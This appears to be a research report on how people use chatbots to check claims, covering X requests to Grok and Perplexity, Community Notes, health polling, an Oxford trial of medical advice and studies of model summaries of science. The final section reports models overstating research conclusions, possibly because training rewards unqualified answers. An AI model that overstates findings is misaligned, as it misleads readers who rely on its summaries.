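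Percentages can mislead here, because search engines' share of all checks can fall even when people use them as much as before. If a group makes 100 checks a month, all with a search engine, and then adds 50 with a chatbot, the search engine's share falls from 100% to 67%.

Survey evidence so far suggests that people mostly use chatbots alongside older ways of checking claims, not in place of them. In the 2025 question about checking, the young people who were keenest on chatbots still named search engines and fact-checking sites about as often as older people did. That isn't proof, since young people might have named search even more often without chatbots. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Wang and Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults still get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

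Over a longer period, Pew surveys show more people going first to search engines and fewer to news organisations. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of US adults in December 2025 went first to their preferred news organisation for more information about a breaking story, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot. When Pew asked a similar question in 2018, 54% went first to a news organisation, 15% to search and 9% to social media. Use of chatbots as a first stop therefore explains almost none of the large shift away from news outlets. With only two surveys, we can't rule out that search peaked somewhere in between and has since begun to lose people to AI. Breaking news is also where chatbots are weakest, so people may behave differently with older claims.

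AI seems more likely to replace other sources within the search engine, where people can keep googling as before but stop reading the linked pages. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people clicked on links less often when an AI summary appeared, though they may also ask different kinds of questions when Google shows one. If this is the main change, search will look as popular as ever in surveys while fact-checkers lose visits.

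Traffic figures for fact-checking sites would help, but the totals alone wouldn't settle the question. Visits rise around elections and depend on what search engines and social networks promote. Meta's decision to end its American fact-checking programme could reduce a site's traffic in the same months that a new AI feature launches. A site might also lose visits from people who only glanced at its headline and now get the same verdict from an AI summary.

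Researchers could get better evidence by recording the searches, website visits and chatbot conversations of a few thousand volunteers for some months before and after they start using a chatbot. They would need to include phone apps, because web browsing records alone would miss many conversations. If chatbots replace search, the new users should look up fewer doubtful claims on Google than similar people who haven't started using one. If people use chatbots in addition to search, those searches should hold steady while the total number of checks goes up.

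Even then, people who take up chatbots may be changing their habits for other reasons, such as a new job or a sudden interest in politics. An experiment could avoid this problem by paying a randomly chosen half of regular users to give up chatbots for a month. If they went back to search engines and fact-checking sites to check claims they doubted, that would be good evidence that chatbots had replaced those tools. If they mostly stopped checking, chatbots had led them to check claims they otherwise wouldn't have.

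France may offer a way to test the effect of search summaries. The Reuters Institute notes that by March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews in every market in its survey except France. If fact-checking sites in neighbouring countries lost visitors from Google after the launch and comparable French sites didn't, the summaries would be the most likely cause. An easier step is to repeat the 2025 checking question and add one about the last claim each person checked, asking what they used and what they would have done without it.

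## What people ask Grok and Perplexity to check on X

X is a much better place than polls to find out which claims people bring to chatbots, because people there question Grok or Perplexity's bot in public. Four research teams have collected large numbers of these exchanges.

### Four collections of requests

The largest collection comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand set out to gather every English-language fact-checking request to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The latest version of their paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. An earlier version counted 1,671,841. Of the four collections, only this one includes Perplexity. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts.

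Bobek and colleagues sampled every kind of exchange with Grok, from fact-checks to jokes. They searched for Grok's replies minute by minute from 7 March to 28 May 2025, then traced each reply back to the question and to the post the question was about. Fewer than half of the 169,137 questions were in English. They used an AI model to assign each question one of nine purposes, based on the exchange and any images in it. Two research assistants labelled 500 exchanges to check the model's labels.

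Mei, Wolfe and colleagues also sampled all kinds of use for *Grok in the Wild* (2026), collecting about 500 conversations a day from mid-August to mid-November 2025, 41,735 in total. The researchers read several hundred conversations to draw up a list of eleven uses. A model then sorted the rest and could put one conversation under several uses.

Wack and Warren's sample of 47,899 requests is newer, from January and February 2026, and more selective. It is a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "fact-check this" or "factcheck this". Replies with those four phrases alone must therefore have numbered close to 480,000 over the two months, or about 8,000 a day.

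| Study | Period | What it collected | Size | Share asking for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *@Grok Is This True?* | Feb–Sep 2025 | English fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,555,275 | 7.6% of all interactions (earlier version) |
| Bobek and colleagues | Mar–May 2025 | Sample of all exchanges with Grok | 169,137 | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | Aug–Nov 2025 | Sample of all exchanges with Grok | 41,735 | 21.7% |
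| Wack and Warren | Jan–Feb 2026 | Sample of requests to Grok with one of four phrases | 47,899 | All, by design |

### How much of the use is checking

It would be a mistake to read the last column as growth. Most of the difference probably comes from how each team counted.

Mei and colleagues let a conversation count under several uses, so their percentages add up to about 156%. General information-seeking was the largest use, at 51%, and 16% of those conversations also counted as fact-checking. They made up more than a third of all the fact-checking conversations in the study. The model that Bobek and colleagues used could assign only one label, so it would have put some such conversations under "information request" (36.6%) rather than "verification". Mei and colleagues also classified each conversation by the single role that Grok played in it. Grok acted as a "truth arbiter" in 11.2%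 of them, about half the share that counted as fact-checking.

The 7.6% is harder to compare because it covers only English requests, the total includes exchanges with Perplexity, and the definition is probably narrower. Bobek and colleagues told their model to count requests for evidence or sources as verification, so their count could include "Where does this number come from?", which a count of requests to fact-check a post might well leave out.

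Roughly a tenth to a fifth of what people ask these bots on X is a request to verify something. Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average in the autumn of 2025, according to Mei and colleagues, and 21.7% of that is roughly 68,000 fact-checks a day in all languages. Indicator put the number of people asking at "tens of thousands" a day in March 2026.

Some of these people already know what answer they want. Mei and colleagues found that 18.9% of conversations involved a user seeking support for their side of an argument, and 13.5% involved a debate with Grok itself. Questions beginning "isn't it the case that" were typical. One user kept asking Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to make a point in the thread. Requests for fact-checks were also more common deep in a conversation, where people are more likely to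 be arguing, than at the start.

### What the claims are about

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 38.0% of exchanges with Grok concerned politics, 35.5% entertainment, 21.8% science, 21.6% the economy, 9.5% war and 8.7% health. An exchange could have more than one topic. These figures cover everything people asked Grok, including who sang a song and how a black hole forms, so they aren't a breakdown of requests to check claims.

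People seem to ask for checks on health and science much less often than on politics. Renault and colleagues report that fact-checking requests focus on politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren used keywords to sort the posts people asked about into ten topics, and 41% matched none of them. Of the posts that did match, 26% were about war and geopolitics, 25% about politics and government, 4% about health and medicine, and 2% about science, climate and the environment. A post about MMR and autism would have counted as health, since "vaccine" and "autism" were both keywords. Keyword sorting is crude, but better sorting would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

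Mei and colleagues' examples include questions about a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office, sports rumours, conspiracy theories and whether a picture was AI-generated. Many of the requests dealt with race, immigration or gender, such as whether there was a "white genocide" in South Africa or how far colonialism had harmed Africans. A chatbot can check a rumour about a death against news reports, but the question about colonialism is partly a matter of judgement and cannot be answered well with "true" or "false".

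In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true. Another 4.6% were about whether someone had really said a quotation, and 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. This matters to the dispute between optimists and critics because most of the errors on Full Fact's list involved recent images and videos, whereas the optimists have been studying factual statements, which are the more typical request in this data.

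The 5% is probably too low, though. People who doubt a picture tend to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and Wack and Warren's four search phrases included neither. Bobek and colleagues list "Is this real?" as a standard verification request, and about half of the posts in their sample had an image or video. The share may also jump during a war. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025. It found that Grok's fact-checks were inconsistent and that Grok had trouble recognising AI-generated footage.

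### Half of the questioned posts were true, according to Grok

Wack and Warren mainly wanted to know how often people doubt things that are true. After excluding replies and posts that had since disappeared, they had 29,294 posts. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these, and 51.4% of those 19,042 were judged true. Across all the posts with any answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%.

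The result changes little with different ways of counting. Counting each request separately lowers the share of true verdicts to 46.9%, because people asked more often about posts that Grok judged false. Excluding requests that looked like jokes or jibes raises it to 53.2%. The share was 54.9% among the least-liked fifth of posts and 49.1% among the most-liked fifth. Topic also made little difference, with health at 49.6% and science at 58.3%.

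By the time the researchers retrieved the posts in August 2026, 11.5% had been deleted, hidden or removed. False posts may have been more likely to disappear. But even if only 30% of the missing posts were true, the overall share of true posts would drop by two or three points.

A bigger concern is that all these verdicts come from Grok. To check them, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the requests to a Perplexity model that searches the web, without showing it Grok's replies. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Adjusting the count of separate requests for these disagreements puts the share rated true at 50.2%, plus or minus about four points.

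Individual mistakes matter less here than they would to someone relying on one answer. If Grok misjudged a fifth of true posts and a fifth of false ones, the errors would mostly cancel out, and the real share of true posts would be about 52%. If it instead rated a fifth of false posts as true and made no other mistakes, the real share would be only 39%. So the finding depends on Grok not being heavily biased towards rating posts as true.

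The Perplexity check is some evidence that it doesn't, since Perplexity disputed Grok's "false" verdicts slightly more often than its "true" ones. However, both systems search much the same web, so the same pages could mislead both. Comparing Grok with professional fact-checkers would be a better test. In *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checkers agreed with Grok much less often than Perplexity did here, though they also often disagreed with each other.

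Perplexity was also instructed to judge only the central claim and ignore missing context, so a post that reported a real death after a vaccination and hinted that the vaccine was to blame could pass as true.

If roughly half of the claims people ask about are true, existing systems of correction are badly matched to those requests. Wack and Warren analysed a database of fact-checks by 39 organisations and found that 8% of the verdicts were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. The exception is Wisconsin Watch, an American outlet, where 73.7% of verdicts were "true". It answers questions that readers send in, which suggests that other fact-checkers publish so few "true" verdicts because they look for claims to debunk and so choose ones that appear false.

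Volunteers on X wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, or 27.3% of all notes on the sampled posts. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings compared with 50.0%), but X's filter kept all of them from appearing.

Someone who asks "is this true?" may have no opinion yet or hope the answer is yes, so it doesn't follow that half of people's doubts are rejections of true claims.

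The figure also depends on the mix of posts that people see. Nobody knows what share of posts making factual claims on X are true, but suppose it is 90%. If people picked posts to question at random, 90% of the questioned posts would be true. For that share to fall to about half, people would have to be eight or nine times as likely to question a false post as a true one. So people could be fairly good at spotting doubtful posts and still question many true ones, because true posts would be so much more common.

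### How deep the habit goes

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once and 1.46% appeared five times or more. But the sample's 169,137 exchanges were probably no more than a few percent of all exchanges with the two bots in the spring of 2025, since earlier figures from Renault and colleagues imply about 22 million over eight months.

Sampling on that scale makes regular users look like one-time users. If every user had asked Grok 20 questions and the sample caught one exchange in 50, two-thirds of users wouldn't appear at all, and 82% of the rest would appear exactly once. The real pattern was surely more uneven, and plenty of people must have tried Grok once and lost interest, but the 76.8% figure doesn't show how many. Finding out would require the complete history of a random set of users.

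Among users who appeared once, verification made up 20.2% of requests and debate 10.3%. Among those who appeared more often, verification made up 15% and debate 18.6%. Heavy users of Grok on X seem to be drawn more to arguing than to checking. They are also unlikely to be typical of the public, since more than three-quarters of the users that Mei and colleagues looked up had posted at least 1,000 times.

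It is unclear how many requests are sincere. Wack and Warren's model discounted about a quarter, but Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. Bobek and colleagues classified 9.9% of prompts as humour, but they counted all prompts, not only requests for checks. Both people and models find it difficult to detect sarcasm in three words of text. "Is this true?" under an obvious joke is probably a joke too, but under a politician's boast it could be a sneer or a real question.

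Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. At that time X set tighter limits for users who didn't pay, and by October 2026 X was restricting replies to paying subscribers when demand was high. The answers are often hard to check, since only three in ten of the replies in Wack and Warren's data named a source.

Few other people see a typical fact-check by Grok. The median reply had 44 views in Bobek and colleagues' data and 20 views after 48 hours in Mei and colleagues'. The posts that started these conversations had a median of 39,304 views. The average reply had 147 views because a few were widely seen. At 68,000 fact-checks a day, a similar average would add up to about 10 million views a day.

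### Coverage and speed compared with Community Notes

Grok's main advantage over Community Notes is coverage. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 15.6% received at least one note and 3.3% had a note on display. Grok answered 30,390 requests about the same posts.

Bobek and colleagues found even less overlap in 2025, when 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a note and 0.9% had one that raters found helpful. Their sample includes posts that people wanted Grok to translate or make fun of, which hardly need a note. Among posts that people asked Grok to verify, 10.0% had a note and 2.2% had one that raters found helpful.

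Volunteers concentrate on popular posts. In Wack and Warren's data, 34.4% of the most-liked fifth of posts had a note, compared with 1.2% of the least-liked fifth, so someone who doubts an obscure post is unlikely to find a note on it. Notes were also more common on questioned posts about politics, crime and health, about a fifth of which had one, than on those about sport or the economy, where the share was about a ninth.

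Grok's speed helps the person who asks far more than it helps the post's audience. Grok answers within a minute or so, but in Bobek and colleagues' data, the median verification request came six hours after the post. The first Community Note came after a median of 10 hours, and the first helpful one after 21. Grok therefore usually answers before a note appears, but by then many of the people who will ever see the post have already scrolled past it.

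The volunteers aren't especially slow to write notes, either. On 45.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that received a note, volunteers wrote the first one before anyone asked Grok, and the median first note came half an hour after the first request. Most of the delay comes from waiting for raters to agree. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, just 55 had one displayed before the first request to Grok. X could speed up Community Notes considerably by finding a faster way to reach agreement, even if volunteers wrote no sooner.

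Grok and the volunteers who write notes on X sometimes reach opposite conclusions. Wack and Warren found 152 posts that Grok had called true but that also displayed a note marking them as misleading. They used a model to classify the 171 notes on these posts. In 57.3% of the notes, the writer said the central claim was false, so either the note or Grok was wrong. In 37.4%, the writer didn't dispute the central claim but objected to the framing, missing context, an outdated figure or a minor detail. Grok and the volunteer could both be right in those cases, though a reader would learn more from the note than from a bare "true".

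### How far X can stand for private chats

Most conversations with chatbots are private, and no published study appears to have counted how many include requests to check a claim. Several studies come close, but their categories are too broad to count these requests separately.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets. The largest, WildChat, contains conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a public service and agreed to release. Political content appeared in 3.9% of all conversations. Among political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% involved working through a document and 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. Fact-checking falls under seeking information, and Zu doesn't report it separately.

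Requests to verify political claims still can't be much more than 4% of these conversations, and are probably far fewer, since questions like "how does this benefit work?" also count as political information-seeking.

Other researchers sort messages into asking, doing and expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a model that does this. "Asking" covers any request for information or advice, so a question about whether MMR causes autism would fall into the same category as a request for a recipe. The instructions for separating work from other use give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message unrelated to work. That question is, or nearly is, a request to check a health claim, but the study has no category for such requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also classifies conversations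 by purpose, topic and whether people are asking, doing or expressing.

*WildClaims* (2025) examines the factual claims that ChatGPT made in 3,000 logged conversations, rather than claims that people asked a chatbot to check. It estimates that between 18% and 51% of the conversations contained at least one ChatGPT claim that needed checking. Many of these claims came up while people were using ChatGPT for other tasks, such as editing a text. Private chats may therefore introduce claims that need checking as often as they settle them.

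Private requests probably differ from those on X. A request on X nearly always concerns somebody else's post, often about the day's politics, and the person asking knows that others may read it. In private, people can ask about something a relative said at dinner or a symptom they would not mention in public. Zu's data show that an audience matters. Of the conversations that users had chosen to share through a public link, 18.7% had political content, compared with 3.3% in WildChat. In the shared conversations, 25.0% of the political messages expressed an opinion or argued. People share their more interesting conversations, so part of the gap in political content reflects what they choose to publish.

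Some of the findings on X should therefore apply to private checking better than others. The political slant is probably stronger on X than in private, and people there probably use Grok more often to support their side of an argument. Health probably makes up a larger share of private checking than the 4% or so on X. The share of questioned claims that are true, half on X, could be higher or lower in private. Private users aren't trying to embarrass anyone, so they might ask about more claims that turn out to be true, but they may also ask about more home remedies and family rumours.

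Private chats matter more because there are so many of them. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If one in a thousand was a verification request, that would be 18 million requests a week, more than ten times the number Renault and colleagues counted on X in eight months.

A first estimate would not be hard to get, because WildChat is public and Wack and Warren have published the instructions they used to sort requests on X. A researcher could adapt those instructions to find the verification requests in WildChat, then compare the topics and the share of true claims with those on X. WildChat users aren't representative of chatbot users either, but they weren't asking in front of an audience.

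## Health and science claims brought to chatbots

Few of the posts that X users ask Grok to check are about health. But health is one of the most common subjects people raise with chatbots in private, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The best figures on how many people ask chatbots about health come from American polls.

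KFF found that the share of US adults who used AI chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% by May 2026.

| How often people use AI for health information | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

Daily use hardly changed. Most of the new users ask every week or two, or only now and then.

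The monthly figure fits with a late-2025 Gallup poll, reported by the Associated Press (2026), in which about a quarter of adults had used AI for health information in the past 30 days. Questions without a short time limit give less consistent results. In March 2026, KFF found that 32% of adults had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year, yet two months later 60% said they used it for health at least "occasionally". People who had asked once and couldn't remember when could easily choose that answer. The Pew Research Center's figures vary too. A Pew report in April found that 22% had used chatbots for health information, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). In June, Pew listed eight possible reasons for using one, and 34% of adults picked at least one.

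*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in that June survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The share was also 44% among college graduates, but 23% among people with no more than a high school education. Use differed even more by feelings about AI, from 60% among people mainly excited about its spread to 21% among those mainly concerned.

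KFF, by contrast, found that about three in ten people use AI for health monthly, with little difference by education or income. Educated people may be more likely to have tried it without being more likely to use it regularly. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the biggest increases were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

### Personal advice and public claims

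Most of the uses these polls ask about are personal. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The Associated Press interviewed a Texan woman on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of phoning her doctor.

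People use AI for health questions mainly because it is convenient. In KFF's March poll, 65% of those who had done so said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 36% said a major reason was being more comfortable looking things up privately. About a fifth said they couldn't afford to see a provider, and nearly as many said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

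*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, gives the most detailed list of subjects, drawn from the Gallup poll. Among people who had used AI for health in the past month, 59% had asked about nutrition or exercise, 58% about physical symptoms, 46% about the side effects of medication, 44% for help interpreting medical information and 38% about a diagnosis or condition.

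None of these polls measures how many people ask a chatbot whether a health claim they have heard is true. Some of the questions about nutrition and side effects must do this, but the polls don't count them separately. Gallup would count a question about whether seed oils cause inflammation under nutrition, along with one about what to eat before a marathon, though only the first is probably a check on something the person saw online. The published analyses of ChatGPT logs don't separate such questions either, because they sort messages by broad purpose.

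A chatbot's error rate on medical advice is not a reliable guide to its error rate on health claims. The right advice about a headache depends on the person's age, what else hurts and how quickly the pain came on, so the chatbot has to get those facts from the user. The question of whether research has proved that the MMR vaccine causes autism has the same answer for everyone, and it contains nearly everything the chatbot needs.

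People often seek advice and check a claim in the same question. A parent who types "Should my son have his MMR jab next week if he has a cold?" wants advice, but may also be worried about autism. A good reply might answer the question about the cold without addressing the false claim that the vaccine causes autism, because the parent didn't mention it. Counting only explicit requests to check claims would miss conversations like this, where a chatbot could correct or reinforce a belief without being asked about it.

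### Confidence and what people do next

In KFF's May survey, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI, though only 14% were very confident. More people were confident about judging information from social media (61%), family and friends (77%) or a doctor (80%). Among people who use AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident about judging information from AI, compared with 51% of everyone else.

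Practice might make people better at spotting mistakes, or confident people might be more willing to use AI. The poll didn't test whether anyone's confidence was justified. In 2024, 42% were confident, but KFF's question that year covered all kinds of chatbot information, so comparing the two polls can't show a trend.

Most people who use chatbots for health information find it at least somewhat helpful, but few strongly trust it. Pew found that 47% of these users call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Gallup found that only 33% of recent users trusted the information, but it also let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and another third chose that option. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

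Many users go on to see a professional. KFF found in March that 58% of people who had used AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. The lower figures in KFF's June report are not comparable, because they cover only people who use social media for health information. In that group, 36% said they follow up with a doctor at least most of the time to verify what they have read, 35% consult another online source such as WebMD, and 21% check a government health site.

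Even the 58% doesn't measure checking, because some of these people had an appointment anyway and used AI to prepare for it. In the Gallup poll, 59% of recent users had asked AI before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. A few treat the answer as final, and 14% said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days, which was surely the right decision for some of them. Many people would never think of making an appointment about a public claim such as the one about MMR, so these figures probably overstate how often people ask a doctor about a chatbot's answer.

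### Vaccine myths among people who use AI for health

KFF's May survey also asked about four false vaccine claims, and people who use AI for health at least weekly were more likely to believe some of them. Of these users, 35% said it was probably or definitely true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of people who never use AI for health. The gap was wider for social media, at 37% and 16%.

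| Comparison | Believe or lean towards believing the MMR claim | Factors KFF says it controlled for |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health weekly / never | 35% / 20% | Age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship |
| Use social media for health weekly / never | 37% / 16% | Age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship |
| Lack a trusted provider / have one | 39% / 24% | The same four and insurance coverage |

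The figures for trusted providers come from KFF's news release, *Poll*, which lists insurance among the controls for all three comparisons. The full report mentions insurance only for the third.

Controlling for these factors means comparing people of similar age, education and so on, so that the result doesn't simply reflect, for example, AI users being younger. KFF reports that the link with AI remained statistically significant after this adjustment, but doesn't give its size. The 15-point gap is unadjusted, and the adjusted gap could be much smaller.

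There are reasons to doubt the explanation that chatbots mislead people about vaccines. The MMR claim is one of the easier ones for a chatbot to get right, and most health questions aren't about vaccines. The belief was also almost as common in June 2023, when far fewer people were probably using chatbots for health. At that time, 24% of adults thought the MMR claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 26% in May 2026.

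That near-flat trend is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Weekly use of AI for health rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026. If every new weekly user had gone from a 20% chance of believing the claim to a 35% chance, belief across the population would have risen by only one point, which a poll with a three-point margin of error couldn't detect. The harm chatbots can have done so far is also limited, because weekly users are only a fifth of adults. Even if AI had caused all of their extra belief in the claim, it would account for about three of the 26 points.

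People who already doubt vaccines may also be more likely to consult chatbots. Someone who distrusts official advice has a reason to look for another opinion, and 21% of Gallup's recent users said they had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. KFF's newsletter reports that only 40% of adults are confident that the CDC can act without outside interference. Uncertainty could have the same effect as distrust, since people who can't decide whether a claim is true have good reason to ask about it. KFF puts 31% of adults in a "mixed middle" who give a mixture of true and false answers about the four claims and are unsure about at least half of them. People who use AI for health are somewhat more likely to be in this group.

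The third possibility is that lacking a trusted doctor leads people both to ask chatbots and to believe myths. Alex Montero, lead author on KFF's vaccine report, told CIDRAP News that the findings underline the role providers may play (*New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation*, 2026). NORC found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. KFF doesn't report adjusting the AI comparison for whether people have a trusted provider, so the controls it reports don't rule this explanation out.

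Lacking a trusted provider can't account for much of the gap by itself. Only 16% of adults say they have no provider they trust, and they are 15 points more likely than others to believe the MMR claim. Even if the difference between AI users and non-users were large, with 30% of weekly users and 10% of non-users lacking a trusted provider, it would produce a gap in belief of three points, not 15. The pattern across the four claims doesn't fit well either. Having a trusted provider makes a larger difference for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, which 46% of people without one believe, compared with 24% of people with one. If lacking a trusted provider explained the link with AI use, the link should be especially clear for that claim, but KFF reports it only for the claims about measles and mRNA vaccines. The yes-or-no question about a trusted provider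 is crude, and a finer measure of trust in medicine might explain more.

Social media use could also explain the gap between AI users and non-users. Some people use both AI and social media for health every week, and they may have picked up the myth on TikTok or Facebook. KFF doesn't report controlling for social media use when it compares the two groups. It could test this quickly, because the same 2,480 people answered questions about AI, social media and trusted providers. If the gap almost disappeared after controlling for social media use and trusted providers, there would be much less reason to suspect chatbots.

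Most of the gap is probably a selection effect. The claim was common before chatbots were, few users probably asked about it, and social media users show the same pattern more strongly. KFF's poll doesn't rule out that chatbots mislead some people, particularly those who ask leading questions over a long conversation. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to know what people believed before they started using AI and what they then asked it.

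A randomised trial summarised in KFF's newsletter avoids the selection problem, though it concerns a different vaccine. The HPV vaccine protects against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The researchers gave more than 1,200 parents either existing public health materials about it or a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to respond to each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Both approaches immediately made parents more inclined to vaccinate, but after 45 days only the written materials still had an effect. Neither meaningfully raised the number of children vaccinated.

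This result counts against the argument that chatbots persuade people by answering each person's own reasons. The chatbot did that but did no better than a text written for everyone. However, the trial measured whether parents intended to vaccinate, which also depends on how urgent the vaccine seems and how easily they can get an appointment. A parent could stop believing that the vaccine is dangerous and still put off vaccination.

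### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The best-known experiment on chatbots and health tested personal advice. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Some of the 1,298 participants, recruited in Britain, used one of three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), while a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

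The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task.

The models nearly always recognised the illness when they had the whole story, but the success rate fell by some 60 points when a person was doing the asking. On what to do next, the models were right in little more than half the cases even with all the facts, so that rate had less room to fall. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested to The New York Times that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, which contain much less of the looser decision-making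 that doctors pick up through experience.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, small differences in wording produced very different answers, and many replies mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users. One participant told a model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details about where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but would probably have suggested gallstones if it had been given those details.

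The trial's most quoted example was a pair of conversations about the bleed on the brain. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, concluded from them that "very, very small words make very big differences". Both participants mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other described "the worst headache ever", and the model told them to seek emergency care.

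The second participant also gave the model better evidence, though, by saying that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs of a bleed on the brain. The first answer was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, as the model told the second participant, and it should at least have asked the first how the pain began. Bean argues that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on patients to know what matters.

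OpenAI told The New York Times that it had since retired the model used in the trial, that its replacements were significantly better on health questions, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help with the most common failure, missing information, but the company's figures don't measure whether people make better decisions. Measuring that would take another trial with human participants. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages that would also track performance over time.

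There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that participants were asking about made-up patients. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. And a right answer helps only if the person follows it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, though most of these studies measured intentions rather than behavior.

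The most important cause of failure in the trial, users leaving out symptoms, is mostly not a problem in claim-checking, because someone who pastes in the MMR claim has no symptoms to describe. The other two causes still apply, because a leading question can change the answer and a reply can obscure a clear "no" with qualifications. So the trial is good evidence that medical exam scores overstate what users get from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about whether someone who asks about a health rumour will come away with the right verdict.

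### When summaries overstate the research

Many science claims reach the public as summaries of a single study, so checking them means finding out what the study showed. Chatbots suit this task because they can put a technical paper into plain language. People on X seldom ask Grok to check science claims, but a chatbot also has to summarise research when it uses a paper to judge a claim about diet, medicine or the climate.

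Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts to find conclusions that were broader than the researchers' own. For instance, a paper might report that a treatment "was effective" in a group of patients, and the summary might say that it "is effective", as though the result held for everybody.

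Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Human writers overgeneralise too, but in a direct comparison the models had 4.85 times the odds of producing a broad generalisation. This is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies. If people overgeneralised in 10% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 35%.

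Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages reflect early 2025. The finding that newer models did worse is more worrying, because it means general progress in AI doesn't guarantee progress on this problem. One possible reason is that training rewards answers that people find clear and helpful, and sentences with fewer qualifications read better.

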